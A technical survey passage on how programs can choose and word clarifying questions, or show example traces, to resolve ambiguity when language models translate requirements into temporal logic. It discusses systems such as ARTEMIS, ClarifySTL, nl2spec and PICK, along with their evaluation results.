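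How much an even split helps also depends on what earlier labels have already ruled out. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* compared several orders for picking the next rival formula, including one that prefers evenly splitting traces. When the program continued until no distinguishable rival was left, the even-split order needed 15.7 labelled traces on average and a smallest-formula-first order needed 16.2. Ten of those were random traces labelled at the start, which had already eliminated most of the formulas, so the orders themselves needed 5.7 and 6.2. The order mattered far more when the program considered only three rivals before stopping. Even splitting then found the right formula in all 100 runs on unrestricted traces, while starting with the rivals most similar in behaviour found it in 64. Many of those similar rivals were the same formula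 written differently, so the program ran out of questions too early.

A program could also skip this selection and let a language model make up a clarifying question. Kobalczyk and colleagues compared the two approaches on code generation, where each yes/no question asked whether a proposed test case was correct. This task is closer to temporal logic than the animal game is, because the program can run every candidate on the test and get an exact answer, just as it can evaluate every formula on a trace. The table shows the percentage of generated programs that passed the benchmark's hidden tests after four questions.

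| Model | HumanEval, model's own question | HumanEval, best of five by gain | APPS, model's own question | APPS, best of five by gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 70.8 | 85.6 | 62.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.6 | 81.5 | 62.9 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.8 | 87.5 | 60.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.0 | 65.8 | 18.5 | 26.9 |

Choosing by gain helped in all eight comparisons. The researchers say it helps stronger models less, and GPT-4o-mini does improve by only two points on HumanEval. But on the harder APPS problems, GPT-4o-mini improves by 12 points, more than any other model in the table. All four models are far behind those of late 2026, so the size of the benefit today is uncertain. No people took part in either experiment; a language model answered the questions about animals, and a reference program answered the ones about code.

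### ARTEMIS: balanced questions about parts of a sentence

ARTEMIS, a system by Mendoza and colleagues, is the fullest application of balanced splitting to temporal logic. It comes from requirements engineering, where sentences are longer than robot commands and engineers must check every formula before verifying safety-critical software against it.

ARTEMIS has the language model write sentences in a restricted form of English, such as FRETish, instead of formulas. Every sentence in such a language has exactly one translation into LTL. A FRETish sentence has up to six fields, and four of them affect the formula: the scope (when the rule applies), the condition (what triggers it), the timing and the response. In one test requirement for an aircraft, exceeding the sensor limits must "latch an autopilot pullup" when the pilot is not in control and the autopilot is working without failures.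 One possible version in FRETish is "while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup", where "!" means "not".

The language model also splits the requirement into fragments and proposes several versions of each. Here the trigger has two versions. "Upon limit" means the moment the limit is first exceeded, and "whenever limit" means every moment at which it is exceeded. The response has nine versions, including "immediately", "at next point" and "eventually", because "latch" leaves open when the pull-up starts and how long it lasts. Combining the versions gives up to 18 complete formulas. Before seeing any traces, the user confirms that the fragments cover the whole sentence and that each could plausibly fill a FRETish field.

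Next, ARTEMIS asks about each fragment separately. A fragment such as "at next point pullup" has no LTL meaning by itself, so the system constructs a proxy formula that uses only the fragment's variables. A proxy is valid if the rest of the sentence can be held fixed so that the proxy and the full formula agree. Take the simplified full formula G(¬fail ∧ limit → X pullup). Suppose that there is never a failure and that the aircraft exceeds the limit at the first moment and never again. The full formula is then true exactly when the pull-up is on at the second moment, so the proxy is X pullup. The user judges traces in which only *pullup* changes, and does not have to follow five variables at once. For the trigger fragment, the traces show *limit* and one placeholder for the whole response.

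For each fragment, ARTEMIS looks for the trace t that maximises

min(number of candidates that allow t, number that disallow t).

In the lab example this value is 2 for t1 and 1 for t2 and t3. An exhaustive search would try up to 2ⁿ combinations of accepted and rejected candidates. ARTEMIS avoids most of them by first working out which candidates contain or exclude each other, and searching in groups of at most ten. In the aircraft example, ARTEMIS reached "at next point pullup", the last of the nine responses, after three traces, while the pairwise rule could have needed eight. Three yes/no answers can separate only eight formulas, so some of the nine would need a fourth trace.

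Mendoza and colleagues evaluated the system on 218 real requirements from five datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | Requirements | Plausible readings per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | medical ventilator | 121 | 1–64 |
| Robotics | robots working with people in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1–10 |
| Thales | indoor positioning system | 22 | 1 |
| LMCPS | Lockheed Martin autopilot and control-loop regulator | 15 | 1–20 |
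| DeepSTL | driving, robotics and electronics | 14 | 1 |

Each method produced ten candidates per requirement, and its translation counted as accurate if at least one candidate matched a reading that experts considered plausible. ARTEMIS was 1.57 times as accurate as the best competing method with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.43 times with GPT-4.1. This measures whether the right formula is among the candidates. If it is missing, no choice of question can make up for that. For 31 of the 218 requirements, even 1,000 candidates from Gemini did not include a plausible one.

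ARTEMIS and LtlTalk's pairwise method were compared on validation effort using the same candidates, up to 726 for a single requirement. The experts' formulas were added so that a plausible reading was always present. The comparison covered the number of traces the user had to judge, the variables in each trace and its length. ARTEMIS needed 1.74 times fewer traces on average, 2.52 times fewer for requirements with more than ten candidates, and 10.83 times fewer at best. The largest number of traces for one requirement was 11, against 93 for the pairwise method. The modest overall average is expected, because with two or three candidates both methods need about the same number of questions. ARTEMIS's traces also had 1.4 times fewer variables, 3.3 on average, but were slightly longer, at 3.1 moments against 2.6. Generating them took 19 seconds on average and 41 minutes in the slowest case.

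A program played the user and accepted or rejected each trace by checking it against an expert's formula, so its answers had no errors from misreading or fatigue. The figures therefore count questions. They don't measure how long a person would take or how many answers would be wrong, and they leave out the step of confirming the fragments, which the researchers considered negligible. Engineers may find it easier to judge a pull-up signal separately from the conditions that triggered it, as the researchers expect, but this hasn't been tested with people.

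### Questions that people can answer

A trace that divides the candidates perfectly can still be a bad question. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. Dividing the range in half leads to asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could see. They also prove that under volume removal, a popular method for choosing such questions, showing the same motion twice gets the highest possible score.

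Information gain avoids this if the program has a model of how people answer. The gain can also be written as

EIG(q) = H(answer) − average of H(answer, given what the user wants).

The first part is high when the program cannot predict the answer, and the second is high when users themselves would be unsure despite knowing what they want. For the identical motions, both parts are at their maximum, so the gain is zero.

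In the lab example, suppose users misjudge t1 one time in five, perhaps because they see a robot waiting outside and assume it will still fetch the badge, but misjudge t2 only one time in twenty. With equal priors, the gain of t1 drops from 1 bit to 0.28 and that of t2 from 0.81 to 0.56, so the unbalanced question, t2, now has twice the gain of the balanced one.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their method with 15 people who used two simulations and 12 who watched a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by information gain and 15 chosen by volume removal, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain questions as easier to answer in all three settings. In both simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. Participants chose between two motions rather than judging a single trace, and the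 ease was self-reported, but this is direct evidence that the way questions are selected affects how easy people find them as well as how many are needed.

A temporal-logic program rarely has a good model of its users' mistakes, but it can instead use the number of moments in the trace, the number of propositions the user must follow, and the number of things that differ at once. Bıyık and colleagues use the last of these, penalizing a question less when its two motions differ much more in one respect than in any other. For a single trace, a natural comparison is a run that every candidate accepts, here one where the robot gets the badge and enters holding it. t2 and t3 each change one thing about that run: in t2 the robot stays out, and in t3 it puts the badge down before entering. t1 changes two, since the robot neither gets the badge nor enters. If each change subtracts λ bits from a trace's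 score, t1 scores 1 − 2λ and t2 scores 0.81 − λ, so the program should start with t2 when λ is above 0.19.

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this form for program synthesis. The score is the share of candidates that even the least helpful answer would remove, minus λ times the question's complexity, which is based, for instance, on the number of conditions the question mentions. In one of the paper's motivating cases, a photo-editing task, the example that best separates the candidate programs is a picture of a crowd, and the user would have to label every face. Users answered the system's questions 38% more accurately than those of earlier methods. But the system also replaced labelling with multiple choice, so the improvement can't be credited to the complexity penalty alone. Kobalczyk and colleagues also include a cost term in their theory, but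 they kept it constant in their experiments. A developer therefore has to find the right λ for temporal traces by testing.

### Differences that could do harm

Information gain treats all mistakes alike. Confusing A with C means at worst a missed or needless visit to the lab, but if the user meant D, a robot trained on any of the other three formulas may walk into the lab without a badge. A decision-theoretic approach assigns a loss to each mistake and chooses the question that leaves the lowest expected loss.

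Suppose the priors are 0.45 for A, 0.06 for B, 0.45 for C and 0.04 for D. The program may ask one question, and then it trains the robot on the most likely remaining formula. Missing D incurs a loss of 100, and any other mistake incurs a loss of 1. Without a question, the expected loss is 4.51.

| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0.47 | 4.45 |
| t2 | 0.99 | 4.06 |
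| t3 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

Question t2 is clearly the best by information gain, and t3 is the worst. But t3 is the only one worth asking by expected loss, because it removes nearly all the risk even though the user will probably give the expected answer.

The selection rules of ARTEMIS, LtlTalk and *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* do not include losses of this kind, even though ARTEMIS is meant for safety-critical systems, perhaps partly because somebody has to supply the numbers. A rougher version needs only a list of sensitive propositions, such as being in a restricted room or near a person. The program first asks about any traces on which candidates disagree because of one of these propositions, then uses information gain to choose among the remaining traces.

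The advantage of t3 also depends on what the program does when more than one candidate formula is still possible. If it trained on D whenever D was still possible, the expected loss would be 0.96 with no question and 0.51 after any of the three questions, so it should ask the easiest one.

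## Putting the difference into words

A distinguishing trace such as the waiting robot proves that A and B differ, but to ask about the difference in words, the program still has to work out what it is and describe it without words that people misread, such as "until". It can look for the difference in how the formulas are written or in which traces they accept.

### Locating the difference

A formula can be drawn as a syntax tree, with its main operator at the root and that operator's arguments below. Suppose the command is "Carry the badge whenever you are in the lab, and go to the dock", and the translator proposes two candidates for finite traces:

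φ = G(lab → badge) ∧ F dock

ψ = G ¬(lab ∧ ¬badge) ∧ F G dock

The program walks down both trees together. If two operators differ but take the same number of arguments, it records them and keeps going. When the trees no longer match, it records the two differing parts and stops there. Here it records *lab → badge* against *¬(lab ∧ ¬badge)*, and *dock* against *G dock*. It then replaces one part of φ at a time with its counterpart from ψ and tests what changed.

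| Part of φ | Replacement from ψ | Still equivalent to φ? | Now equivalent to ψ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| lab → badge | ¬(lab ∧ ¬badge) | yes | no |
| dock | G dock | no | yes |

The first difference is only notational, so the whole disagreement comes from the second, and *G dock* is the distinguishing subformula of ψ. On a finite trace, F G dock is true exactly when the robot is at the dock at the last moment, so the question for the user is "Must the robot still be at the dock when the errand ends?"

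Two formulas are equivalent if an exhaustive search finds no trace that distinguishes them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* proves that this search always ends when it uses formula progression, because rewriting a formula can produce only finitely many different formulas.

### Asking about the extra condition

For A and B, the alignment finds a single difference, U against W. That is correct but doesn't help with the wording, since the user would have to know what separates the two operators. But A is contained in B, so the program can look for a condition χ that B lacks, such that

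A ≡ B ∧ χ.

In general, if φ is the stricter candidate and ψ the looser one, χ must accept every trace that φ accepts and reject every trace that only ψ accepts. It can either accept or reject the traces that both candidates reject. A suitable χ always exists, because φ itself qualifies, so the aim is to find a short one. The program can try simple shapes such as F p, G ¬p and G(p → q), along with the subformulas of φ, from shortest to longest.

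For A and B, this gives χ = F badge. "Must the robot get the badge?" would still be a poor question, because someone who meant B might say "yes" while picturing a robot on its way into the lab. To find the missing context, the program finds the traces that satisfy B, the looser formula, but violate χ. In those traces, the robot never gets the badge and never enters the lab. So χ matters only when the robot never enters the lab, and the question becomes "Must the robot get the badge even if it never goes to the lab?"

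| Stricter, looser | χ | Traces that χ rules out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | F badge | No badge and no lab visit | Must the robot get the badge even if it never goes to the lab? |
| C, A | F lab | Badge but no lab visit | Once it has the badge, must the robot also go into the lab? |
| D, B | G(badge → G(lab → badge)) | In the lab without a badge it once had | After getting the badge, must the robot be holding it whenever it is in the lab? |

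These questions divide the four candidates exactly as the traces t1, t2 and t3 do, so the program can choose among the questions by the same calculation. The first question has a drawback for someone who meant C, because it describes an errand without a lab visit, which that person already considers a failure. Asking the second question first avoids this problem.

A and D overlap only partly, so neither is the other plus a condition. The program can compare each of them with A ∨ D, which accepts whatever either of them accepts. Here A ∨ D is equivalent to B, so the first and third questions in the table cover the two sides of the disagreement. A user may answer "yes" to both. That combination means A ∧ D, which isn't among the candidates.

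### Where alignment fails

Two formulas can look very different when a single condition separates them. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", where the letters are places. The avoidance may apply only to C or to the whole command:

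φ₁ = F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A)

φ₂ = F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A

If we walk down the two trees in order, we find three differing parts, and we must replace all three to turn φ₁ into φ₂. But φ₂ is equivalent to φ₁ ∧ G[0,10] ¬A, so one question is enough: "If the robot goes to B, must it stay out of A for the whole ten seconds?" Asking only about staying out of A "on the way to B" would be wrong, because a robot that reaches B after three seconds and enters A after eight also violates φ₂.

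Fushimi and colleagues get their candidates from a grammar parser, which keeps up to 40 parses of a sentence and merges those that lead to the same formula. On 12 test sentences, this method recovered every reading the researchers had identified by hand, including five for one sentence. Because each candidate comes from a parse, the program can also identify which phrase causes the ambiguity. It could ask whether "while avoiding A" belongs to C alone, but that is a question about grammar, and the question about the ten seconds is closer to what the user cares about.

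Several small differences can also interact. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) records a translator's attempts at a driving requirement that whenever a reverse-motion inhibit is active during the next 60 seconds, the system must update a result within 10 seconds. The intended formula has the form G[0,60](inhibit → F[0,10] updated), but the first attempt was F[0,60](inhibit ∧ F[0,10] updated). Changing only the outer F to G gives a formula that requires the inhibit to be active the whole time. Changing only ∧ to → gives one that is satisfied if the inhibit is off at any moment. Neither is equivalent to the intended formula or the first attempt. The program has to swap both operators together and treat them as one difference in meaning, which is whether the update must follow every time the inhibit is active or at least once.

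If no short χ or small set of swaps explains the disagreement, the program may do better to describe examples. *An Interim Summary on Semantic Model Differencing* (2014), which covers comparing versions of software models, chooses concrete examples over a compact mathematical description of all the differences because engineers should find examples easier to understand. *Summarizing Semantic Model Differences* (2014) divides the examples into groups and presents one from each. For the driving requirement, one group contains runs in which the inhibit never comes on, and another runs in which it comes on twice but only one update follows.

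### Quoting the user's own words

A question is easier to follow if it points to the part of the command that caused it. In nl2spec, a system by Cosler and colleagues, the language model provides this link by returning, along with each formula, pairs that match a phrase from the sentence with a piece of logic. The system queries the model several times (three in the experiments) and shows the most frequent translation of each phrase, with a score for how often it came up and a drop-down menu of alternatives. The user can edit, delete or add pairs, and the model translates again with the corrected pairs in its prompt.

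One of the test sentences was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b to hold at the same step as a or at the next one. nl2spec produced G(a → X X b), which requires b to hold exactly two steps after a. Aligning the trees shows that the formulas differ only in b ∨ X b versus X X b, and the phrase "b must hold in the next two steps" is paired with exactly that part. A program could ask: "You wrote 'in the next two steps'. Must b hold exactly two steps after a, or is it enough if b holds at the same step as a or one step later?" Some speakers would mean neither of these, but that b must hold at both of the next two steps.

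nl2spec doesn't ask such questions itself. Its users correct the logic directly, and the experiment shows only that this works for people who know the logic. Five experts wrote 36 difficult sentences, and nl2spec translated 16 of them correctly at first. The researchers then edited the pairs and got 15 more right, with at most three rounds of translation each. Mendoza and colleagues object that checking even such small pieces of a formula can be as hard as writing them.

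The program also needs to check the pairs before using them in a question. The language model writes them as part of its explanation, and they may not cover the whole formula. In some pairs, the logic is not a complete formula. For example, to correct G(a ∧ b) as a translation of "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the researchers matched "b holds as well" with "→ b", which has no meaning by itself. The program should quote a phrase only if the logic paired with it appears in the candidate and contains the distinguishing subformula. Otherwise, it can quote the whole command.

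### Templates and paraphrases

Once the program has the difference, it must express it as a sentence. The most predictable way is to use a fixed template for each shape of χ. The developer writes a few forms of each atomic proposition, such as "get the badge" and "be holding the badge", and the program inserts them into the template. F p becomes "Must the robot … at some point?" and G(p → q) becomes "Whenever …, must …?" The same formula always gives the same sentence, and a developer can check every template in advance.

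Templates that follow the syntax tree too closely produce bad English. In the survey by Greenman and colleagues, "x₁ is always true" is an acceptable translation of ¬F ¬x₁, but a literal template would give "it is not the case that at some point x₁ is not true". Simplifying the formula first solves this, but it doesn't help with wording that is exact only for people who know the convention. In FRETish, the restricted English that ARTEMIS uses, "upon" and "whenever" have different fixed meanings that most users would not guess.

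A template can also describe things at too low a level. In *LLM-based framework to support the construction of valid formal models*, Guta and Kusper (2025) used a language model to turn the requirements of a web shop into software design diagrams, and fixed rules to turn the diagrams back into English. The requirement to add an item to a cart came back as a long passage listing the item's data fields. They conclude that mechanical translation is not enough, even when the sentences are well formed, because users cannot easily compare such a passage with what they wrote. Temporal templates can have the same problem if the atomic propositions are low-level, such as "gripper sensor 2 is on".

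A language model writes more naturally and can adapt a sentence to the situation. *Towards Explainable Formal Methods* (Cherukuri, Ferrari and Spoletini, 2022) applied neural translation to turning LTL into English before chatbots became common. But a model can leave out a condition, blur a distinction that the question depends on, or add something plausible that isn't in the formula. How often this happens depends on whether the model compares two formulas directly and writes a question, or first puts each formula into English and then compares the sentences.

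### ClarifySTL: translate first, then compare

*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage system for writing STL requirements. The first stage looks for vagueness, where information such as a time limit, a threshold or a logical connection is missing. The second looks for ambiguity, where the information is there but can be read in more than one way. In each stage, a trained detector decides whether there is a problem, a language model writes a question, and another model call works the user's answer into the requirement. The detector then checks the new text, and the cycle repeats until it finds no more problems.

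For ambiguity, the question comes from four steps:

1. GPT-4o translates the same requirement into STL several times at a temperature of 0.9, a setting that makes its output more varied. Everywhere else the system uses 0.
2. It translates each candidate back into English. The prompt fixes how to express each variable and symbol, so that the descriptions don't differ merely because of synonyms.
3. It compares the descriptions with each other and with the original requirement, and writes a report of the discrepancies.
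4. It writes a question from the requirement and the report. The prompt restricts the question to differences that the report lists.

The user can reply that nothing is ambiguous, and the system then keeps the requirement as it is. If the answer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, the system asks the user to restate what they meant. The questions improved as the number of candidates rose to about three. Adding more helped little, and large numbers made the questions worse.

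The team built a dataset called AmbiEval to train and test the system. It has 9,200 labelled examples, 6,000 for vagueness and 3,200 for ambiguity, each with a reference question written by a person. GPT-4o created the defects by rewriting clear requirements from two existing STL datasets. It might replace a signal's name with "it" or move "within 30 seconds" so that the starting point is unclear. Two annotators with STL experience confirmed that each ambiguous sentence had several readings. Because the ambiguities are artificial, they may be easier to locate than those in sentences people write themselves.

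Three graduate students with at least two years of STL experience then judged the generated questions. A question counted as correct if it identified the ambiguous part of the requirement, and as clear if it was easy to understand and act on. The table shows the percentage of questions about ambiguity that they judged correct.

| Question writer | Simple prompt | Comparing formulas | Comparing back-translations |
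|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 67.1 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.7 | 60.5 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.0 | 67.6 | 94.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6 | 66.7 | 94.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 47.5 | 68.6 | 93.6 |

Comparing back-translations instead of formulas raised correctness by 25 to 30 points for every model. Clarity rose by 5 to 10 points and reached 90.6% for GPT-4o. Three computer science students with basic STL training wrote questions for the same task, and 76.6% were correct. They did better than every model that compared formulas but worse than every model that compared back-translations.

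This is the most direct evidence on how to word the difference, and the effect is large. It probably arises because these models handle English better than logic, so it may be smaller for the much stronger models of late 2026. The experiment also did not test the obvious alternative, a program that computes the difference with an equivalence test and gives the language model only χ to put into words. The judges knew STL and assessed whether a question pointed at the right place, but they did not have to answer the questions.

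Back-translation can introduce errors. Two annotators checked the descriptions against the formulas and found that 95.2% of GPT-4o's preserved the overall meaning, compared with 90.8% of GPT-4o-mini's. If errors are independent, two GPT-4o descriptions are both right about 91% of the time, and three are all right about 86% of the time. The question often still works despite such an error. Mixing wrong candidates in with reasonable ones lowered correctness only from 95.1% to 94.3%. Fang and colleagues attribute this small drop to real ambiguities showing up in several candidates, while translation errors tend to appear in only one.

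The team also tested the whole ClarifySTL system with ten people who had at least three years of STL experience. For requirements with an ambiguity of meaning, the final formula was right 92.8% of the time on one dataset and 93.4% on the other. The best general-purpose model, given a single prompt, reached 74.3% and 61.4%. On a stricter measure that compares formulas symbol by symbol, ClarifySTL beat the best earlier translator by 14.3 and 13.5 points in the results table (the abstract gives slightly smaller gains). When the researchers replaced the ambiguity-question generator with a simple prompt, the average number of rounds per requirement rose from 3.7 to 6.0, so bad questions take more of users' time as well as reducing accuracy.

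A simpler design would skip the discrepancy report and show the back-translations themselves, as in a proposal at the 2026 NASA Formal Methods Symposium (NFM) that has developers select among back-translated interpretations. This removes one step at which a language model can go wrong, but the developer has to find the difference between several sentences that may be identical except for a few words.

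### An answer that the formula loses

ClarifySTL's own worked example shows that a good question doesn't guarantee a good formula. The user wants signal x₂ to decrease for the next 30 seconds if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds. The system asks by how much x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

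F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

The formula doesn't tie the 30 seconds to x₁. Both sides of the arrow count from time zero, so G[0,30] covers the first 30 seconds of the run. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula constrains x₂ during those first 30 seconds but not between 100 and 130 seconds, the only period the user asked about. To tie the interval to x₁, the second operator has to be inside the first, as in G[10,150](x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30] …). This version still starts a new interval at every moment when x₁ is above 0.2, so restricting it to the first such moment requires another condition. The original formula also gets the other answer wrong, because it replaces a decrease of 0.5 with a fixed ceiling of 0.5.

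The system misses both errors because it repeatedly checks the English requirement, which is clear by then, instead of the formula. Ye and Yin criticize clarification methods in general for the same reason, because even a perfectly clear requirement can be translated into the wrong formula. Their own system therefore asks the user after the translation. It restates each formula in English, and the user accepts the restatement or explains what is wrong with it, for up to ten rounds.

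The system writes the restatement from the formula's syntax tree and must preserve every comparison, threshold, time limit and level of nesting. The component that writes it receives only the formula. If it were also given the user's requirement, it might describe what the user wanted rather than the formula's actual meaning, which would hide the translator's mistake. The same precaution makes sense for any program that describes candidate formulas in words.

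Ye and Yin tested seven models on 500 requirements written by experts. Feedback raised the accuracy of the four strongest from 81–89% at the first attempt to 98–99%. Language models judged the restatements and wrote the corrections, and the accuracy with feedback is the share of formulas they accepted. Experts reviewed 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B reached 88% instead of 98% when it was told that it was wrong but not how, so the content of the feedback matters.

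Decisions based on restatements agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases (99.5%), while models that compared requirements directly with formulas agreed in 92.8% and 94.4% of cases. This is consistent with the ClarifySTL result, but the comparison is weaker. The direct judges worked on a different set of 500 cases, and each was a single model, while the restatement method used a majority vote of three models. The gap may therefore come partly from the cases or the voting.

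In a further study, people worked on 40 requirements with each of the seven models, for a total of 280 sessions. They accepted a formula in 202 sessions and wrote 730 corrections. With the four strongest models, they accepted 154 out of 160. An accepted formula can still be wrong, however. When Ye and Yin made the automatic judge wrongly accept 10% of bad formulas, the share of accepted formulas for one model rose to 92%, while the share that were correct fell from 76% to 62.5%. Siu and colleagues found that people tend to approve specifications they are asked to check, so a high acceptance rate could reflect either good formulas or lenient users.

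Two of the logged cases from the automatic runs show what an imprecise restatement does. In one, the translator correctly wrote that solar generation must be greater than household demand, but the restatement had "not equal to". The simulated user rejected the correct formula ten times in a row. In the other, hazard lights had to start flashing within half a second whenever the driver pressed a switch or the car placed an emergency call. The system accepted

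(switch → F[0,0.5] flash) ∧ (call → F[0,0.5] flash),

which has no G in front. This formula applies only at the first moment of the run, so a driver who presses the switch a minute later has no guarantee of any lights. Earlier attempts had included the G, and the last repair dropped it. The restatement had only described two rules that must both hold, and a reader naturally takes a rule to apply at all times. This is the implicit "always" that Greenman and colleagues found among students and researchers, now in an automatic judge.

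### Translating the question back

The program can catch most of these errors before the user sees the question. It writes out what each answer would mean as a complete statement, has a translator turn the statement back into logic, and tests whether the result is equivalent to the candidate the answer stands for. The translator must not see the candidates or the original command, or it may reproduce the expected formula.

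For the question about fetching the badge, the two statements are:

| Answer | Statement to translate | Must be equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The robot must not enter the lab before it has had the badge. It must get the badge even if it never goes to the lab. | A |
| No | The robot must not enter the lab before it has had the badge. If it never goes to the lab, it doesn't have to get the badge. | B |

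The program should compare complete meanings. A translator might turn the second sentence of the "yes" statement into F badge or into G ¬lab → F badge. These are different formulas, but adding either one to B gives A, so a program that compared only the extra conditions would reject a good question. If an answer stands for several candidates, as "yes" does for A and C, the program also checks that each of them implies the translated condition and that the candidates on the "no" side do not.

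The check would have stopped the solar-power restatement in the first round, because "not equal to" translates into a different comparison. It would probably have stopped the hazard-light restatement too, since most translators would read the two rules as permanent and put the G back. If the check were applied to the final formula as well as to the questions, it would also expose ClarifySTL's lost answer, because a faithful description of that formula refers to the first 30 seconds of the run and the user's clarified requirement does not.

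*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) applies the same idea to translations from English into formal languages. It formalises a sentence, translates the formula back into English, formalises the result and requires the two formulas to be equivalent. If they are not, a language model looks for the step that went wrong. The paper treats passing this check as necessary but not sufficient, and the same applies to questions. Suppose the program describes A as "stay out of the lab until you have the badge" and the translator always reads "until" as U. The sentence passes, but a user who reads "until" as W will think it describes B. To catch this, the program can translate the sentence several times with different models and require every result to be equivalent to the candidate. If some results match A and others match B, the sentence is still ambiguous. "Get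 the badge at some point, and don't enter the lab before then" is much less ambiguous.

Evidence from other fields also suggests caution about round-trip checks. *claimcheck* (2026), a study of whether formal specifications match their descriptions, cites a test on mathematical statements in the proof language Lean. A round-trip check scored 0.65 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, against 0.85 for the rival method. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026), on program verification, warns that a round trip doesn't always show whether the original translation was right. It instead checks, clause by clause, that each text covers everything in the other. This is a reasonable substitute for the equivalence test when a solver cannot compare STL formulas completely, although it relies on a language model's judgement.

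A failed check doesn't show whether the wording or the second translation was wrong. The program can have the model reword the statement and test it again, or use a template that a developer has already checked. If neither passes, it can show the user a distinguishing trace instead.

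## Showing behaviours instead of describing them

A demonstration-based question shows the user one or more behaviours and asks for a judgement on each. It starts from a distinguishing trace, such as t3, in which the robot gets the badge, puts it down and enters the lab without it. Written out moment by moment, t3 might be "nothing, *badge*, nothing, *lab*". Most users would find that no easier to understand than a formula, so the program has to turn it into something they can watch or picture.

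### From a trace to a scene

Every way of displaying a trace leaves something out, and sometimes it leaves out the very thing the question is about.

| Display | Good for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Path on a map | Places and routes | Waiting, the order of visits where the path crosses itself, and facts without a location, such as holding the badge |
| Animation | Order and timing | Whatever would happen after the last frame |
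| Row of states | Every proposition at every moment | Routes, distances and real durations |
| Policy rollout | What a trained robot does | Behaviour that the formula allows but this robot doesn't choose |
| One-sentence story | The events that matter | Everything the sentence omits, which the user fills in |

On a floor plan, t3 is a line from the front desk to the lab. A run in which the robot keeps the badge gives the same line, so a user who sees only the path can't tell whether the robot broke D. The drawing needs a symbol where the robot puts the badge down. An animation shows that moment, but only briefly, and a viewer watching the door may miss it.

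A policy rollout is a recording of what a robot does after training. A developer might train one robot on each candidate and show the user both recordings. With A and B this can fail, because B gives full reward both to a robot that waits and to one that fetches the badge. If the robot trained on B fetches it, the two recordings look alike although the formulas differ. A badly trained robot may also violate the formula it was trained on, and the user would then reject a candidate because of a training failure. It is safer to compute the distinguishing trace first and have a simulated robot follow it.

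The difference between A and B is hard to show in any visual display because it depends on something that doesn't happen. For finite traces, the scene has to make the end visible, for instance with a message that the errand is over and a list of what the robot is carrying. For infinite traces, PICK, the system by Prasad and colleagues, draws a row of panels connected by arrows, with a final arrow back to an earlier panel to show that the panels inside that loop repeat forever. This notation is exact, but people have to learn it, and PICK's test participants first went through a tutorial with practice questions. A sentence such as "The robot goes back and forth between the dock and the hall and never stops" can be understood without training.

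The program also has to decide how much detail to show in a route. Danas and colleagues considered individual grid squares unnecessary for telling the formulas apart, so a route can list just the rooms and landmarks. A coarser route also gives the user fewer details to object to.

As short scenes, the three traces from the lab example could read as follows.

| Trace | Scene | If the user accepts it | If the user rejects it |
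|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | The robot drives past the badge on the front desk and waits in the corridor. It never takes the badge and never goes into the lab. The errand is over. | B or D | A or C |
| t2 | The robot takes the badge from the front desk and waits with it in the corridor. It never goes into the lab. The errand is over. | A, B or D | C |
| t3 | The robot takes the badge from the front desk, puts it down outside the lab and goes in without it. The errand is over. | A, B or C | D |

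Each scene explicitly mentions the missing event, and none contains the word "until". The question that follows should be "Would this be all right?" rather than "Is this what you meant?", because a speaker who meant B would allow the waiting robot but probably did not have it in mind.

### How PICK builds its questions

PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout) works with three formal languages: LTL; regular expressions, or regexes, which are patterns that describe valid strings of text; and access-control policies, which specify who may do what with which data.

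A language model proposes several candidates for the user's description. Prasad and colleagues consider about four a good default because it gives the user a real choice without being tiring. PICK merges equivalent candidates and computes where the remaining ones disagree. If two candidates φ and ψ overlap, it can choose one scenario that only φ accepts and one that only ψ accepts. If ψ contains φ, it can choose one that both accept and one that only ψ accepts. The search stops after about a second so that the user doesn't have to wait, even if a better scenario might exist.

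The user accepts or rejects each scenario, or marks it as unsure. Each answer can count for or against every candidate, and a candidate drops out after two votes against it. PICK keeps showing scenarios until one candidate or none is left. All earlier answers stay on the screen, where the user can compare and change them.

PICK shows scenarios two at a time. The idea comes from psychology, where research on perceptual learning and "contrasting cases" suggests that people notice finer distinctions when similar examples appear side by side. PICK doesn't always make the most of this, because its algorithm doesn't ensure that the two scenarios differ in only one feature. For A and B, it could pair t1 with a run in which the robot gets the badge and enters the lab, which differs from t1 in two respects. Pairing t1 with t2 would be better, because the main difference between them is whether the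 robot takes the badge, and both candidates accept t2 but only B accepts t1.

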